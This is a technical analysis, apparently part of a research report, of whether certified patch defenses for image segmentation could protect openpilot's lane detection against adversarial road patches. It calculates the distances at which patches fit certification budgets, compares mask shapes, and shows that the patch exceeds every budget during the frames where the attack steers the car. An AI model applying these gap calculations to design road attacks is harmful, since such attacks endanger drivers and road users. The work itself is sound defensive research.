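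A patch within the usual budgets can cover a whole lane dash. A dash 10 cm wide and 3 m long that begins 15 m ahead of the reference camera and 1.8 m to the side fits in a rectangle of about 24 × 12 px, well inside the 36 px square of a 1% patch. The dash itself covers about 69 px, or 0.05% of the model input (all calculated). A defense could fail on every lane marking in the picture and still certify most of the pixels, so the 63.55% for ADE20K is weak evidence of how well it would protect lane detection.

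A long solid line is easier in principle. A patch of 1% hides only part of it, so the inpainting model could use the visible ends to continue the line across the gap, but the line would have to be in exactly the same position in every copy. At 20 m, a 10 cm line is 4.6 px wide in the model input (calculated), so a repainting error of a few pixels would change the class of most of the line's pixels.

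Certified recall for lane lines would also limit only the erasure of real lines. It would not limit false lines, such as the one that stickers created for Tesla's Autopilot. Yatsura and colleagues could not derive a useful bound on such false detections, because an attacker might turn any uncertified pixel into any class. Ruling out a false line requires certifying the road pixels where it would appear. An inpainting model can restore that broad, even surface more easily than a painted dash, so false lines may be easier to certify against, though Yatsura and colleagues did not test this.

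### Certificates and road scenes

Demasked Smoothing appears to have no published certified successor for segmentation as of October 2026. The related work section of *MRCert* lists only this method, by Yatsura and colleagues, for the task. There also appears to be no published patch certificate for lane detection. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker certify object detectors against patches that hide objects, but detecting objects is a different task from locating lane lines.

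HiCert's tests include a German collection of traffic sign pictures, each with a single label, as in ImageNet. For a 2% patch and a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies 91.7% of the signs, compared with 74.3% for the basic method. This shows that the approach works for signs, but not whether it works for lane detection, because the small sign pictures contain no lanes.

Some attacks on the segmentation of whole road scenes use patches close in size to the usual budgets. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) pasted a 200 px square into the centre of 2048 × 1024 px images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. The square covers 1.9% of the picture (calculated). A patch made for the model SegFormer lowered that model's mean intersection over union to 45, from 81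 with a patch of random noise. For BiSeNetV2, the score fell from 68 to 30.

The other five models lost between 4 and 13 points, and a patch made for one model had almost no effect on the others. Shekhar and colleagues added the patches digitally, facing the camera, so their results do not show how a marking lying flat on the road would affect the models. The images are still a ready test for Demasked Smoothing, whose published sweeps include patches of 2%.

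## At what distance does a road patch fit within the certified area?

A dirty road patch 5.4 m wide and 36 m long fits within 1% of the reference camera's model input only when its near edge is at least 43 m away. At 7 m, where the main attack begins, the patch exceeds every budget that Yatsura and colleagues tested. A sticker strip half a metre wide fits within the same 1% at 11 m or more. These distances and all those below are calculated from the camera to the marking's near edge, assuming a level camera and a flat road unless stated otherwise. The budgets come from experiments on general photographs, not on road attacks.

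### Comparing areas

The simplest comparison sets the patch's footprint equal to the budget and solves for the near-edge distance *D*. For a patch *W* metres wide and *L* metres long, and a budget of *B* pixels, the equation is

*(f² h W / 2) × (1/D² − 1/(D + L)²) = B*

The patch's footprint shrinks steadily with distance, so trial and error quickly finds where it drops to 1% of the model input, or 1,311 px. For a width of 5.4 m, *f² h W / 2* is about 2.73 million, so the second bracket has to equal 0.000481. With a 36 m patch, the bracket is 0.000510 at 38 m, 0.000480 at 39 m and 0.000452 at 40 m, so the patch drops to 1% at 39 m.

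The other rows follow in the same way. All the distances in the table are calculated.

| Budget | Role in the tests by Yatsura and colleagues | Distance, share of full frame | Distance, share of model input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Largest patch tried for detection | 7.2 m | 19.1 m |
| 2% | Largest patch tried for recovery | 11.2 m | 28.9 m |
| 1% | Main detection tests | 15.6 m | 39.0 m |
| 0.5% | Main recovery tests | 21.5 m | 52.0 m |

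Raising the certified area from 1% to 5% of the model input only halves the minimum distance at which the patch fits, because the area the patch covers in the image grows quickly as the car approaches.

Lengthening the patch increases these distances only up to a limit. If the patch ran to the horizon, the far-edge term would vanish and the equation would reduce to *D = f √(h W / 2B)*. For a patch 5.4 m wide and an area of 1% of the model input, *D* is 45.6 m. Beyond that distance, a patch of this width covers less than 1% of the input, whatever its length.

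### Shorter patches and stickers

Shortening the patch from 36 m to 12 m reduces the distance at which it covers 1% of the model input from 39.0 m to 31.5 m. The sticker strip, assumed to be 0.5 m by 5 m, fits within the certified area much closer to the car. The figures are calculated by area.

| Budget | 12 m patch, full frame | 12 m patch, model input | Sticker strip, full frame | Sticker strip, model input |
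|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8 m | 16.6 m | always fits | always fits |
| 2% | 10.3 m | 24.0 m | 3.2 m | 7.8 m |
| 1% | 13.8 m | 31.5 m | 4.4 m | 10.3 m |
| 0.5% | 18.4 m | 40.9 m | 5.9 m | 13.4 m |

The strip reaches its largest share just before its near edge leaves the bottom of the picture, when it fills 3.4% of the full frame or 4.98% of the model input (calculated). Its share of the model input is barely within a 5% budget, and a strip slightly wider than the assumed half metre would exceed it.

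### Why the patch's enclosing rectangle has to fit

Comparing areas makes the defense look stronger than it is, because the certificates are for upright rectangles and the patch appears as a trapezoid. The guarantee covers the trapezoid if it lies entirely inside a rectangle that fits the budget, because the guarantee holds for any changes to the pixels in that rectangle, including changes only within the trapezoid.

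From 39 m, the near edge of the 36 m patch spans 126 columns and the far edge 66, and there are 13.7 rows between them. The trapezoid covers 1% of the model input, but its enclosing rectangle covers 1.3%. The rectangle takes the near edge's full width over its whole height, so for a marking in front of the camera its area is

*f² h W L / (D² (D + L))*

The rectangle's area drops to 1,311 px at 43.4 m, where it measures 113 columns by 11.6 rows. In the full frame, the 1% distance increases from 15.6 m to 18.8 m. The table gives the calculated distances at which each marking's enclosing rectangle fits, with values for the full frame before the slash and for the model input after it.

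| Budget | 36 m patch | 12 m patch | Sticker strip, straight ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.2 m / 22.6 m | 8.0 m / 18.2 m | 2.6 m / 5.9 m |
| 2% | 13.9 m / 33.0 m | 11.7 m / 25.7 m | 3.8 m / 8.5 m |
| 1% | 18.8 m / 43.4 m | 15.3 m / 33.2 m | 5.0 m / 11.0 m |
| 0.5% | 25.1 m / 56.8 m | 20.0 m / 42.7 m | 6.6 m / 14.2 m |

For the wide patches, these distances don't depend on the car's position in its lane. As long as the camera is in line with some part of the patch's width, the patch's two near corners are its leftmost and rightmost points in the image, so the rectangle stays the same size when the car moves sideways.

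Sideways position matters for a narrow marking. Placing the sticker strip's centreline 1.8 m to the side increases its 1% distance in the model input from 11.0 m to 13.7 m. The effect is largest for the single sticker 1 cm wide and 1.5 m long. From 6.8 m away and 1.8 m to the side, it covers about 36 px, but its enclosing rectangle takes up the whole 1% budget. All these figures are calculated.

Area is also a misleading guide for the white line that Sato and colleagues drew across the patch area. If the line is 10 cm wide and runs straight ahead for 36 m, its bounding rectangle fits within 1% of the model input from 7.9 m or farther. If the line runs diagonally from one near corner of the patch area to the opposite far corner, the rectangle fits only from 39 m or farther, where the line itself covers about 24 px. The diagonal's rectangle is as tall as the patch and as wide as the average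 of the patch's near and far edges, so it has the same area as the whole patch. All these figures are calculated.

Counting whole pixels increases the required distances a little more, because a rectangle of 113 by 11.6 px can touch 115 columns and 13 rows. In the worst alignment, the 36 m patch fits within 1% of the model input at 45.5 m or farther, instead of 43.4 m, and within 0.5% at 61.4 m or farther, instead of 56.8 m (calculated).

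All of this assumes that the certified area matches the patch in shape as well as size. A square covering 1% of the image has sides of 36 px, and the patch's near edge is wider than that until the patch is about 136 m away (calculated). Masks that run across the whole image can relax this limit.

### Why certifying the full frame doesn't help

Applying the masks to the full frame and certifying against a patch of 1% of it would cover road patches as close as 18.8 m, instead of 43.4 m, but the defense would be much harder to make useful.

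At 18.8 m, the patch's enclosing rectangle is 262 columns wide and 39 rows tall. It lies entirely inside the crop and covers 7.8% of the model input (calculated). Yatsura and colleagues tested detection only on patches up to 5%, and this rectangle is nearly four times the size of the largest patch they tested for recovery.

The mismatch grows as the patch gets closer to the car. A budget of 5% of the full frame covers the patch at 9.2 m or farther. At 9.2 m, the patch's rectangle is wider than the crop, and the part inside the crop fills 37% of the model input (calculated). Calling this a 5% certificate would be accurate for the full frame but misleading about how much of the model input the patch can fill.

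Demasked Smoothing, the method of Yatsura and colleagues, sets no mathematical limit on the detection budget. A defender could set the budget to half the picture and the guarantee would still be valid, but the larger masks would probably leave fewer pixels certified.

Working on the full frame could give the repainting model surroundings that the crop removes, such as the nearest stretch of road and the neighbouring lanes. These might help it continue a lane line across a gap. Yatsura and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and the detector would still receive a picture with a large repainted area.

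### Camera height, field of view and slope

The table shows the calculated distances at which the 36 m patch fits within 1% of the model input. They depend on the camera and the road, and a slope that starts at the patch changes them much more than a plausible error in the camera's height would.

| Set-up | By area | By enclosing rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Reference camera, flat road | 39.0 m | 43.4 m |
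| Camera 10% lower (1.10 m) | 37.3 m | 41.7 m |
| Camera 10% higher (1.34 m) | 40.6 m | 45.1 m |
| Camera twice as high (2.44 m) | 52.0 m | 56.8 m |
| Focal length 10% shorter (view 35° wide) | 35.6 m | 40.0 m |
| Focal length 10% longer (view 29° wide) | 42.2 m | 46.8 m |
| Focal length halved (view 59° wide) | 21.2 m | 24.8 m |
| 2% upgrade starting at the patch | 50.1 m | 55.9 m |
| 2% downgrade starting at the patch | 29.4 m | 32.2 m |

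The reference camera's assumed height of 1.22 m is its least certain dimension, but a 10% error in it changes the distance by less than 2 m. The footprint is proportional to the height, so doubling the height has the same effect as halving the budget. A truck's camera at 2.44 m therefore has the same distances for a 1% budget as a car's camera has for 0.5%.

Focal length matters more because the footprint depends on its square. Halving the focal length, as in openpilot's second, wider input, brings the 1% distance down to 24.8 m by rectangle. The defense doesn't get easier overall, because a lane line in the wider input is also half as many pixels across and so is easier to lose in repainting. If the software steers by both inputs, the patch also has to fit the budget in both, so the narrower view sets the distance.

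On a slope that begins at the patch's near edge, the camera's effective height over the patch depends on its distance from the patch. If a 2% upgrade begins 50 m away, the patch looks as it would on a flat road from a camera 2.22 m high instead of 1.22 m. It therefore looks much taller, and the car has to be farther away before it fits. If the upgrade instead began 20 m from the car and the patch lay farther up it, the patch would fit by area at 43.9 m. All these figures are calculated.

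On the downgrade, the patch looks flatter and fits within the certified area at a shorter distance. This helps the defender less than it seems to, because the driver and the detector also see less of the road. At 61 m, the camera would view a 2% descent edge-on, and from farther away the patch would be hidden (calculated).

Pitch and long, steady hills hardly matter here. A tilt of 1° moves the 1% distance by only a few centimetres (calculated).

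### The budget has to be set in advance

Setting a patch budget for a road means choosing the largest marking to defend against and the closest distance at which the defense must cover it. For each distance, the table gives the calculated maximum width of a 36 m long patch that lies straight ahead and whose enclosing rectangle fits within 1% of the model input.

| Near-edge distance | Greatest width |
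|---|---|
| 40 m | 4.4 m |
| 30 m | 2.1 m |
| 20 m | 81 cm |
| 10 m | 17 cm |
| 7 m | 7.6 cm |

At 7 m, the 1% budget is too small even for a painted lane line 10 cm wide and 36 m long. A patch as wide as a 3.6 m highway lane fits only at 37 m or farther. A defender who set the budget for narrow stickers would have no guarantee against a wider sheet laid at the same place.

### Lane pixels can fail even when the patch fits

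The guarantee can cover a patch only if the patch fits within the budget. Even then, lane-line pixels can fail certification, as many pixels did in the tests on general photographs. These distances are therefore the best case for the defender.

The masks pass over every part of the picture, so the repainting model has to restore lane lines 10 m ahead of the car even when the patch is near the horizon, at 43 m. Lines beside the patch are even harder to restore, because a 10 cm line is only about 2 px wide from 43 m (calculated).

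How well this works depends on the repainting model. For most of their tests, Yatsura and colleagues used ZITS, an inpainting model trained on a large set of pictures of places, resized to 256 × 256 px. When they replaced it with GIN, an older kind of model, in a recovery test on 200 images, the certified share of pixels fell from 47.05% to 32.08%. LAMA, another recent model, came within a percentage point of ZITS for recovery with column masks. A model trained on road images might restore lane lines better than any of these, but nobody appears to have tested this.

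One example is somewhat encouraging for road surfaces. Yatsura and colleagues optimized a patch covering 1% of a street image and placed it on a car's rear window, where it changed the segmentation of a large part of the scene. The recovery defense certified part of the road and part of a building, which kept their correct classes despite the patch. In detection mode, the attack triggered alerts on pixels that had been certified in the clean image. However, the patch was upright, and the example provides little evidence about a line a few pixels wide.

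The patch must be even farther away if the defense has to guarantee in advance that attacked frames will be certified too. Yatsura and colleagues tested this guarantee only for patches covering 0.1% of the image. The rectangle enclosing the 36 m patch shrinks to that share of the model input at 104 m, or at about 125 m when whole pixels are counted (calculated). At 104 m, the patch is less than three pixel rows tall.

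Closer than these distances, the car would have to rely on defenses without a guarantee, and simple defenses do badly against this attack. Sato and colleagues tried five that need no retraining of the lane detector: JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, adding random noise, median blurring, and passing the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs it. Each could lower the attack's success rate at strong enough settings, but those settings also made the car leave its lane in some scenarios with no patch. At settings that didn't disrupt normal driving in any scenario, the attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. They suggest that such methods are built to disrupt faint, pixel-level noise and so have less effect on a pattern large enough to see.

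## Which mask shapes suit wide, flat or scattered markings?

Row masks (horizontal bands across the whole image) suit dirty road patches much better than column masks (vertical bands). If the bands are designed for a square patch that fills 1% of the reference camera's model input, row masks cover the patch 5.4 m wide and 36 m long once its near edge is at least 20 m away, while column masks cover it only once that edge is at least 136 m away (both distances are calculated). However, every row mask that crosses the road hides both lane lines over some distance, and the repainting model has to redraw them.

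### Why area is the wrong measure for bands

A column mask runs from the top of the image to the bottom, so it can hide a marking of any height if the marking is no wider than the design width. Yatsura and colleagues note that a similar scheme works for rows, so a row mask can hide a marking of any width if the marking is no taller than the design height.

The 1% square is 36 px wide in the model input. Column masks designed for that square also cover a strip 36 px wide and as tall as the picture, which fills 7% of the input. Row masks designed for it cover a strip 36 px tall and as wide as the picture, which fills 14%. A line 37 px wide and one pixel tall fills only 0.03%, but in some positions no column mask hides all of it. All these figures are calculated.

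The near edge of the 36 m patch spans *f W / D* columns, and the patch spans *f h L / (D (D + L))* rows. Setting each span equal to the design size gives the distances below. For the model input, these distances are calculated from the published guarantee, and the budgets come from Yatsura and colleagues' tests.

| Square patch budget | Design width or height | Column masks cover the patch from | Row masks cover the patch from |
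|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (detection) | 81 px | 61 m | 10.6 m |
| 2% (recovery) | 51 px | 96 m | 15.3 m |
| 1% (detection) | 36 px | 136 m | 19.9 m |
| 0.5% (recovery) | 26 px | 189 m | 25.1 m |

In the full frame, where the 1% square is 101 px wide, column masks cover the patch at 49 m and beyond, and row masks at 9 m and beyond. Covering the patch at these shorter distances removes much of the lane detector's input, since a band of 101 rows inside the crop would blank out 39% of it. All these figures are calculated.

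Other markings differ in which band suits them. These distances are calculated for the model input and the 1% square.

| Marking | Column masks | Row masks |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 5.4 m × 12 m | 136 m | 14.2 m |
| White line, 10 cm × 36 m, directly ahead | whenever in view | 19.9 m |
| The same line, drawn diagonally across the patch area | 121 m | 19.9 m |
| Assumed sticker strip, 0.5 m × 5 m, directly ahead | 12.6 m | 10.2 m |
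| The same strip, 1.8 m to the side | 20.4 m | 10.2 m |

Moving a marking sideways slants it in the image, so it spans more columns but the same number of rows. Column masks are better only for a long, thin marking that points almost straight at the camera.

A defender who doesn't know the marking's shape could use both sets of masks for detection, because the detection guarantee requires only one mask, from either set, that hides the marking. Twenty column masks and ten row masks would cover anything in the model input that is at most 36 px wide or at most 36 px tall (calculated). But a pixel would then need the same class in all 30 repainted copies, so fewer pixels would be certified and false alerts would be more common. Yatsura and colleagues did not test this combination.

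Area is a reasonable measure for some defenses. *PatchGuard* (2020), which protects image classifiers by masking their internal features, reports that its certified accuracy depended mostly on the number of pixels in the patch, not its shape. The defense still needs an estimate of the patch's shape in advance.

### How much road a row mask hides

A row mask hides a short stretch of road near the car or a very long one near the horizon. The table gives the length of road that a 36-row band hides at different heights in the model input, calculated for a level camera.

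| Rows below the horizon | Road hidden |
|---|---|
| 0 to 36 | everything beyond 31 m |
| 36 to 72 | 15.4 m to 31 m |
| 72 to 108 | 10.3 m to 15.4 m |
| 108 to 144 | 7.7 m to 10.3 m |
| 172 to 208 | 5.3 m to 6.5 m |

The band just below the horizon is the hardest to repaint. The other bands leave some of each lane line visible on both sides of the gap, so the inpainting model can join the ends. This band leaves the lines visible only on the near side. Extending them to the horizon is roughly right on a straight road, but if the road starts to curve 40 m ahead, the band hides the curve. About 160 of the 192 points that the openpilot detector outputs for each line would lie in the hidden part (calculated).

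In practice the bands have to be taller than the patch, unless the defense tries every possible position. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, give a rule for choosing their size. For an image *n* pixels long, a patch *p* pixels long and a budget of *k* masks, each mask starts *s* pixels after the previous one and is *m* pixels long, where

*s = (n − p + 1) / k*, rounded up, and *m = p + s − 1*.

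Applied to the height of the model input and a patch 36 px tall, the rule gives these calculated values:

| Number of row masks | Height of each mask | Road hidden by a mask just below the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 221 | 36 px | beyond 31 m |
| 19 | 47 px | beyond 24 m |
| 10 | 58 px | beyond 19 m |
| 5 | 80 px | beyond 14 m |

Using fewer masks takes less computation but hides more road in each copy. The evidence on this tradeoff comes from classifiers. *PatchCURE* (2023) reports that smaller mask sets made the defense faster but lowered its ordinary and certified accuracy. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which protects classifiers that give several labels to one picture, found that cutting the number of masks from 36 to 16 lowered average precision by at most 2 points, while using only four masks lowered it more. A lane detector may be more sensitive to using fewer masks, because it has to locate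 lines to within a few pixels.

### Both lane lines disappear with the patch

A 5.4 m wide patch centered in a 3.6 m highway lane extends 0.9 m past the lane line on each side. Sato and colleagues redraw the lane lines on top of the patch, which makes those lines part of the attacker's sheet. A mask of any shape that hides the whole patch therefore also hides both lines along the patch's full length.

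The mask's shape determines how much of the lane disappears along with the patch. To hide the 36 m patch from 20 m away, a column mask must be at least 246 px wide, nearly half the width of the model input. With the car in the middle of its lane, this mask hides both lane lines from 13.3 m to the horizon. In general, a column mask just wide enough for the patch hides the lines from two thirds of the patch's near-edge distance onwards, because the lane is two thirds as wide as the patch. A row mask just tall enough for the same patch, at 36 px, hides the lines only between 20 m and 56 m. At near-edge distances under 9.6 m, a column mask would have to span the full width of the input. A row mask for the patch at 7 m must be 133 px tall, which is 52% of the input. All these figures are calculated.

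These results contrast with those on general photographs, where column masks did better than row masks for every segmentation model that Yatsura and colleagues tried on both datasets. Columns certified 4 to 6 percentage points more pixels than rows for detection of a 1% patch, and 10 to 17 points more for recovery from a 0.5% patch (differences calculated from the paper's results). Columns also did better when LAMA replaced ZITS as the inpainting model, certifying 64.21% of pixels for detection, compared with 59.21% for rows.

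Those comparisons use the same square patch for both kinds of mask. A patch on the road looks flat and wide in the image, so a fair comparison is between a column 246 px wide and a row 36 px tall. The column is nearly seven times as thick as the row, so it would probably lose the advantage it had at equal thickness, at least for detection, where the gap was small. The outcome for recovery is less clear because, with row masks, each of the five copies shows only a fifth of the rows, and one band can contain all of the visible road beyond 40 m.

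Results on traffic signs suggest that certification can fail badly when masks hide the decisive part of a picture. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) placed masks at 36 positions over small sign images. A mask at the border raised the error of a normally trained network to about 3%, but the four masks over the centre raised it to between 50% and 59%. The defense certified none of the 651 speed-limit images, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits. Training the same network on masked images removed this weakness at the centre.

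A lane line is an easier case than a digit in one respect, because it usually continues outside the mask. Training a lane detector on frames with missing rows might therefore help, but the experiment with signs can't show how much.

### Wide, flat rectangles

A defender can design masks for a rectangle of any proportions, because the rule by Xiang and colleagues works separately for width and height. The 36 m patch at 20 m fits in a rectangle of 246 × 36 px. For this patch, six positions across and six down give 36 masks of 290 × 72 px, each hiding 16% of the model input. Six full-width row masks, also 72 px tall, would hide 28% each, and six full-height column masks, 290 px wide, would hide 57% each (all calculated).

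The flat rectangle leaves more of the picture visible than the row mask does, but the extra area is mostly beside the car's own lane. At 20 m, the model input shows 11.3 m of road from side to side, and the rectangle hides 6.4 m of it (calculated). The edges of neighbouring lanes may stay visible and help the inpainting model redraw the hidden lines in the right place. However, the rectangle requires repainting and segmenting six times as many copies as the row mask, which may bring very little benefit on a road with only one marked lane in each direction.

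### Several stickers or patch pieces

If an attacker scatters several markings, the defender can either enclose them all in one larger region and use a certificate for one patch, or use a certificate for several patches. *PatchGuard* describes enclosing them as the most straightforward approach but warns that the region can become too large when the patches are far apart. In their ethics statement, Yatsura and colleagues also mention sparsely distributed patches as a way to make certification harder.

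Enclosing works better on a road seen from a low camera than that warning suggests, because markings far apart on the road can lie only a few rows apart in the image. The multi-piece attack by Sato and colleagues places eight sheets on a grid three across and five along. If some sheets are in the nearest grid row and some in the farthest, the row masks for a 1% square cover them all from 19.9 m, the same distance as for the full patch. If the sheets all lie in three neighbouring grid rows, the masks cover them from 17.2 m (both distances calculated). A group of three stickers that fits within the assumed 0.5 m × 5 m strip needs a distance of at most 10.2 m, which is what the whole strip needs.

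A row mask 36 px tall just below the horizon hides all of the flat road beyond 31 m, along with any markings there, however many there are (calculated). It also hides the lane lines, so the inpainting model has nothing beyond 31 m to work from.

#### Certificates for several patches

Hiding each marking with its own mask keeps the road between them visible, but the number of mask combinations grows quickly with the number of markings. *PatchCURE* explains that, for *K* patches, PatchCleanser uses all combinations of *K* masks, so at least one combination removes every patch. According to Zhou and colleagues, two patches require two masks at once for detection and four for recovery.

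The table shows how the number of masked copies grows for a set of 36 masks. It counts every combination of up to the stated number of masks, which is how the traffic-sign defense gets 666 predictions for one patch. The other figures are calculated.

| Separate patches | Masks at once, detection | Copies, detection | Masks at once, recovery | Copies, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36 | 2 | 666 |
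| 2 | 2 | 666 | 4 | 66,711 |
| 3 | 3 | 7,806 | 6 | 2.4 million |
| 8 | 8 | 41 million | 16 | 21 billion |

Using eight masks at once could also hide half the picture (calculated), because each of the 36 masks designed for a 1% square in the model input hides 6.3% of it. From 20 m, one row mask can cover all eight sheets, and this approach needs ten masked copies of the picture in total.

In the voting method that Yatsura and colleagues use for recovery, the number of masked copies grows more slowly with the number of patches. By their condition for several patches, column masks need 13 copies for three patches and 33 for eight. But with patches of 0.5%, the model input has only 20 columns, each visible in only one copy, so 13 of the 33 copies would show nothing (calculated). A certificate that requires all 33 copies to agree would therefore be useless in practice.

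Few published results cover several patches, and most of those cover only two. *PatchCURE* reports "non-trivial robustness" on ImageNet against two patches of 32 × 32 px, which together cover 4% of the picture. Zhou and colleagues found that PatchCURE certified no image against two patches of 48 × 48 px. This suggests that the protection ends somewhere between 4% and 9% of the picture in total (calculated), although the two tests may have used different settings. For segmentation, Yatsura and colleagues tested two patches that each covered only 0.1% of the picture. None of these tests is close to the case of eight separate sheets on a road.

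*PatchGuard* also describes a variant that masks features one by one instead of in a single window. This variant's bound does not depend on the number of patches. The method is for classifiers, so it would have to be redesigned to protect the position of a lane line.

### Masks drawn on the road

Bands and upright rectangles do not use the defender's knowledge that the marking lies on the road. A mask could instead be a rectangle measured in metres on the road surface, which the software projects into the camera image. Like the marking, it would appear large near the car and small near the horizon. The budget would then be a size in metres that stayed the same as the car approached.

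The existing proofs allow this in principle. Xiang and colleagues call a set of masks valid if, for every region the attacker might use, at least one mask covers the whole region, and the regions can have any shape. However, Yatsura and colleagues tested only upright columns, rows and blocks, and the road-plane figures below are calculations for an untested design.

Suppose the defense protects an area of flat road 20 m wide and 60 m long. Neighbouring masks have to overlap by the length of the patch, so that a patch lying across the edge of one mask fits inside the next. To cover a length *n* with *k* masks against a patch of length *p*, each mask therefore needs a length of

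*(n + (k − 1) p) / k*

With six mask positions along the road, each mask must be (60 + 5 × 36) / 6 = 40 m long for a 36 m patch. The same calculation across the road gives a width of 7.8 m. The figures in the table are calculated for six positions in each direction, or 36 masks in total, and assume that the marking lies parallel to the sides of the area.

| Marking | Share of the area | Size of each mask | Share of the area hidden by one mask |
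|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 5.4 m × 36 m | 16% | 7.8 m × 40 m | 26% |
| Patch, 5.4 m × 12 m | 5.4% | 7.8 m × 20 m | 13% |
| Assumed sticker strip, 0.5 m × 5 m | 0.2% | 3.8 m × 14.2 m | 4.4% |

The formula that Lyu and colleagues use would require 135 masks of 7.8 m × 40 m instead of 36 (calculated), because it allows the centre of the patch to lie anywhere in the area, even on its border. The 36 masks are enough because when a patch extends past the border, the part inside is a smaller rectangle that one of them already hides.

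A mask 40 m long leaves 20 m of the lane visible, but how much of the image those 20 m fill depends heavily on where the mask is. If the protected area begins 5 m from the camera, the nearest masks hide the road from 5 m to 45 m, and the road still visible, from 45 m to 65 m, fills fewer than 8 pixel rows. One of these masks near the middle of the lane covers about 63% of the model input. The farthest masks, from 25 m to 65 m, cover only 4% and leave the first 20 m of road visible. Designing for the 12 m patch keeps more of the image visible, because the nearest masks stop at 25 m and leave 27 rows of more distant road. All these figures are calculated.

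Drawing masks on the road also makes the guarantee depend on the camera's calibration. A column or row mask works wherever the marking appears, but a road-plane mask has to be in the right place. If the camera dips by half a degree, everything on the road shifts by 8 rows, and part of the patch could stick out of the mask that should hide it. To allow for this, the defender would have to extend every mask by 8 rows at the top and bottom (calculated), and further for slopes. The certificate would not hold on a road whose shape falls outside this allowance.

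### Masking the bird's-eye view

A lane detector could also work directly on a bird's-eye view. If the same 20 m × 60 m area fills the whole image, the 36 m patch takes up 16% of it at any distance, while the whole patch is in view. Extending the view to 100 m would lower the share to 9.7% (calculated), but the added road would contain little real detail.

Seen from above, the patch is long and narrow, so the comparison between column and row masks is reversed. The patch takes up 27% of the image's width but 60% of its length. With six masks in each set, a column mask would hide 39% of the image and a row mask 67% (all calculated). The column mask hides less, but it removes the car's own lane along the full length of the view, so the inpainting model would have to place both lane lines using only the neighbouring lanes. The row mask leaves 20 m of the lane visible, which may help a lane detector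 more than a larger area of empty road would.

Most published tests cover only smaller shares than these. In *PatchDEMUX*, certified performance was relatively strong for patches of up to 2%, declined for patches of 8% or more and fell close to zero at 32%. The 12 m patch, at 5.4%, is between 2% and 8%, and the 36 m patch is well within the range where performance declined. Those results are for labeling general pictures, so they are only a rough guide to lane detection.

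If the software converts the camera image to a bird's-eye view before masking it, pixels along the patch's edge can mix the attacker's colours with the road's. A single camera row covers 1.4 m of road at a distance of 40 m and 3.8 m at 65 m (calculated), so the attacker's influence can spread that far beyond the patch. The masks would need a margin at least this long, or the software would have to mask the camera image before converting it.

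## Does coverage at long range protect the car as it approaches?

Coverage at long range does little to protect the car, because the patch drives it out of its lane after growing larger in the image than the budget allows. In the main experiments of Sato and colleagues, the simulated car started 7 m from the patch and left its lane about 0.9 s later on average. At highway speed, a 36 m patch fills between 38% and 58% of the reference camera's model input throughout that time (calculated). An earlier alert could help, but certified detection doesn't guarantee one if the distant patch has not yet changed the output.

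### One approach at highway speed

A car travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) moves 1.45 m between frames if its camera records 20 frames a second. The table covers the patch that is 5.4 m wide and 36 m long, and time zero is when the patch's near edge is 7 m from the camera. All figures are calculated for a car that stays in the middle of its lane.

| Time | Near edge of patch | Far edge of patch | Share of model input |
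|---|---|---|---|
| −1.83 s | 60 m ahead | 96 m ahead | 0.35% |
| −1.10 s | 39 m ahead | 75 m ahead | 1.0% |
| −0.45 s | 20 m ahead | 56 m ahead | 4.5% |
| −0.10 s | 10 m ahead | 46 m ahead | 20% |
| 0 s | 7 m ahead | 43 m ahead | 38% |
| +0.06 s | 5.3 m ahead | 41 m ahead | 58% |
| +0.50 s | out of view | 29 m ahead | 56% |
| +0.89 s | out of view | 17 m ahead | 52% |
| +1.30 s | out of view | 5.3 m ahead | 0% |

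The car takes 1.1 s (about 22 frames) to travel from 39 m, where the patch fills 1% of the model input, to 7 m. The patch's share of the input peaks at 58% when its near edge reaches the bottom of the crop, 5.3 m from the camera, and it then covers 71% of the picture below the horizon. After that, the crop cuts off the near part of the patch, but the share falls slowly because the rest still fills the road close to the car. The share stays above 5%, the largest budget Yatsura and colleagues tried for detection, for about 1.7 s (34 frames). In the full frame, the share would peak at 35%, with the near edge 2.5 m away, if the hood hid none of the road. All these figures are calculated.

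Row masks keep the patch covered for longer, but not long enough. Those designed for a 1% square cover it until the car is 19.9 m away, only 0.44 s before the car reaches the 7 m point. At the peak, a row mask would have to hide 182 of the model input's 256 rows. Both results are calculated.

### Why the attack needs many frames

Openpilot limits steering changes to 1.25° per camera frame, however sharp a turn the misled software requests. At that rate, the steering would need almost 20 frames, or 0.98 s (calculated), to reach the 24.5° that openpilot requested in the 1:12 scale test.

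The car's sideways movement builds up even more gradually than the steering angle. Suppose the steering wheel turns at a constant rate *r*, in radians per second, from straight ahead. For a car with speed *v*, wheelbase *b* and steering ratio *n* (the number of degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels), the movement after time *t* is approximately

*v² r t³ / (6 n b)*

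With an assumed wheelbase of 2.7 m and steering ratio of 16, a car at 29 m/s would move sideways 2 cm after 5 attacked frames, 18 cm after 10 and 72 cm after 16. It would reach the line of a highway lane, 73.5 cm away, in about 0.80 s (all calculated). This is the fastest departure the steering limit allows. The attack comes close to it, with average success times of 0.903, 0.887 and 0.886 s for the three patch patterns.

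Because the car's deviation grows with the cube of time, interrupting the attack halfway through would leave the deviation at that point at only an eighth of what the full attack would cause. A defense therefore has to break up the long run of misread frames, but it doesn't have to correct every frame. In this attack, the patch is largest in those misread frames.

The formula leaves out tyre slip, as does the simple motion model that Sato and colleagues used for these tests. The formula gives a sideways acceleration of 6.8 m/s² after 0.8 s (calculated), which is close to the grip limit of ordinary tyres, so a real car at highway speed would probably leave its lane more slowly.

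### How much warning a driver would need

Sato and colleagues use a driver reaction time of 2.5 s, made up of 1.75 s to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 s to act. The figure is for braking, but they argue that taking over the steering from an automated system is comparable. Drivers who rely on such a system may need longer. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 s after the system stopped working.

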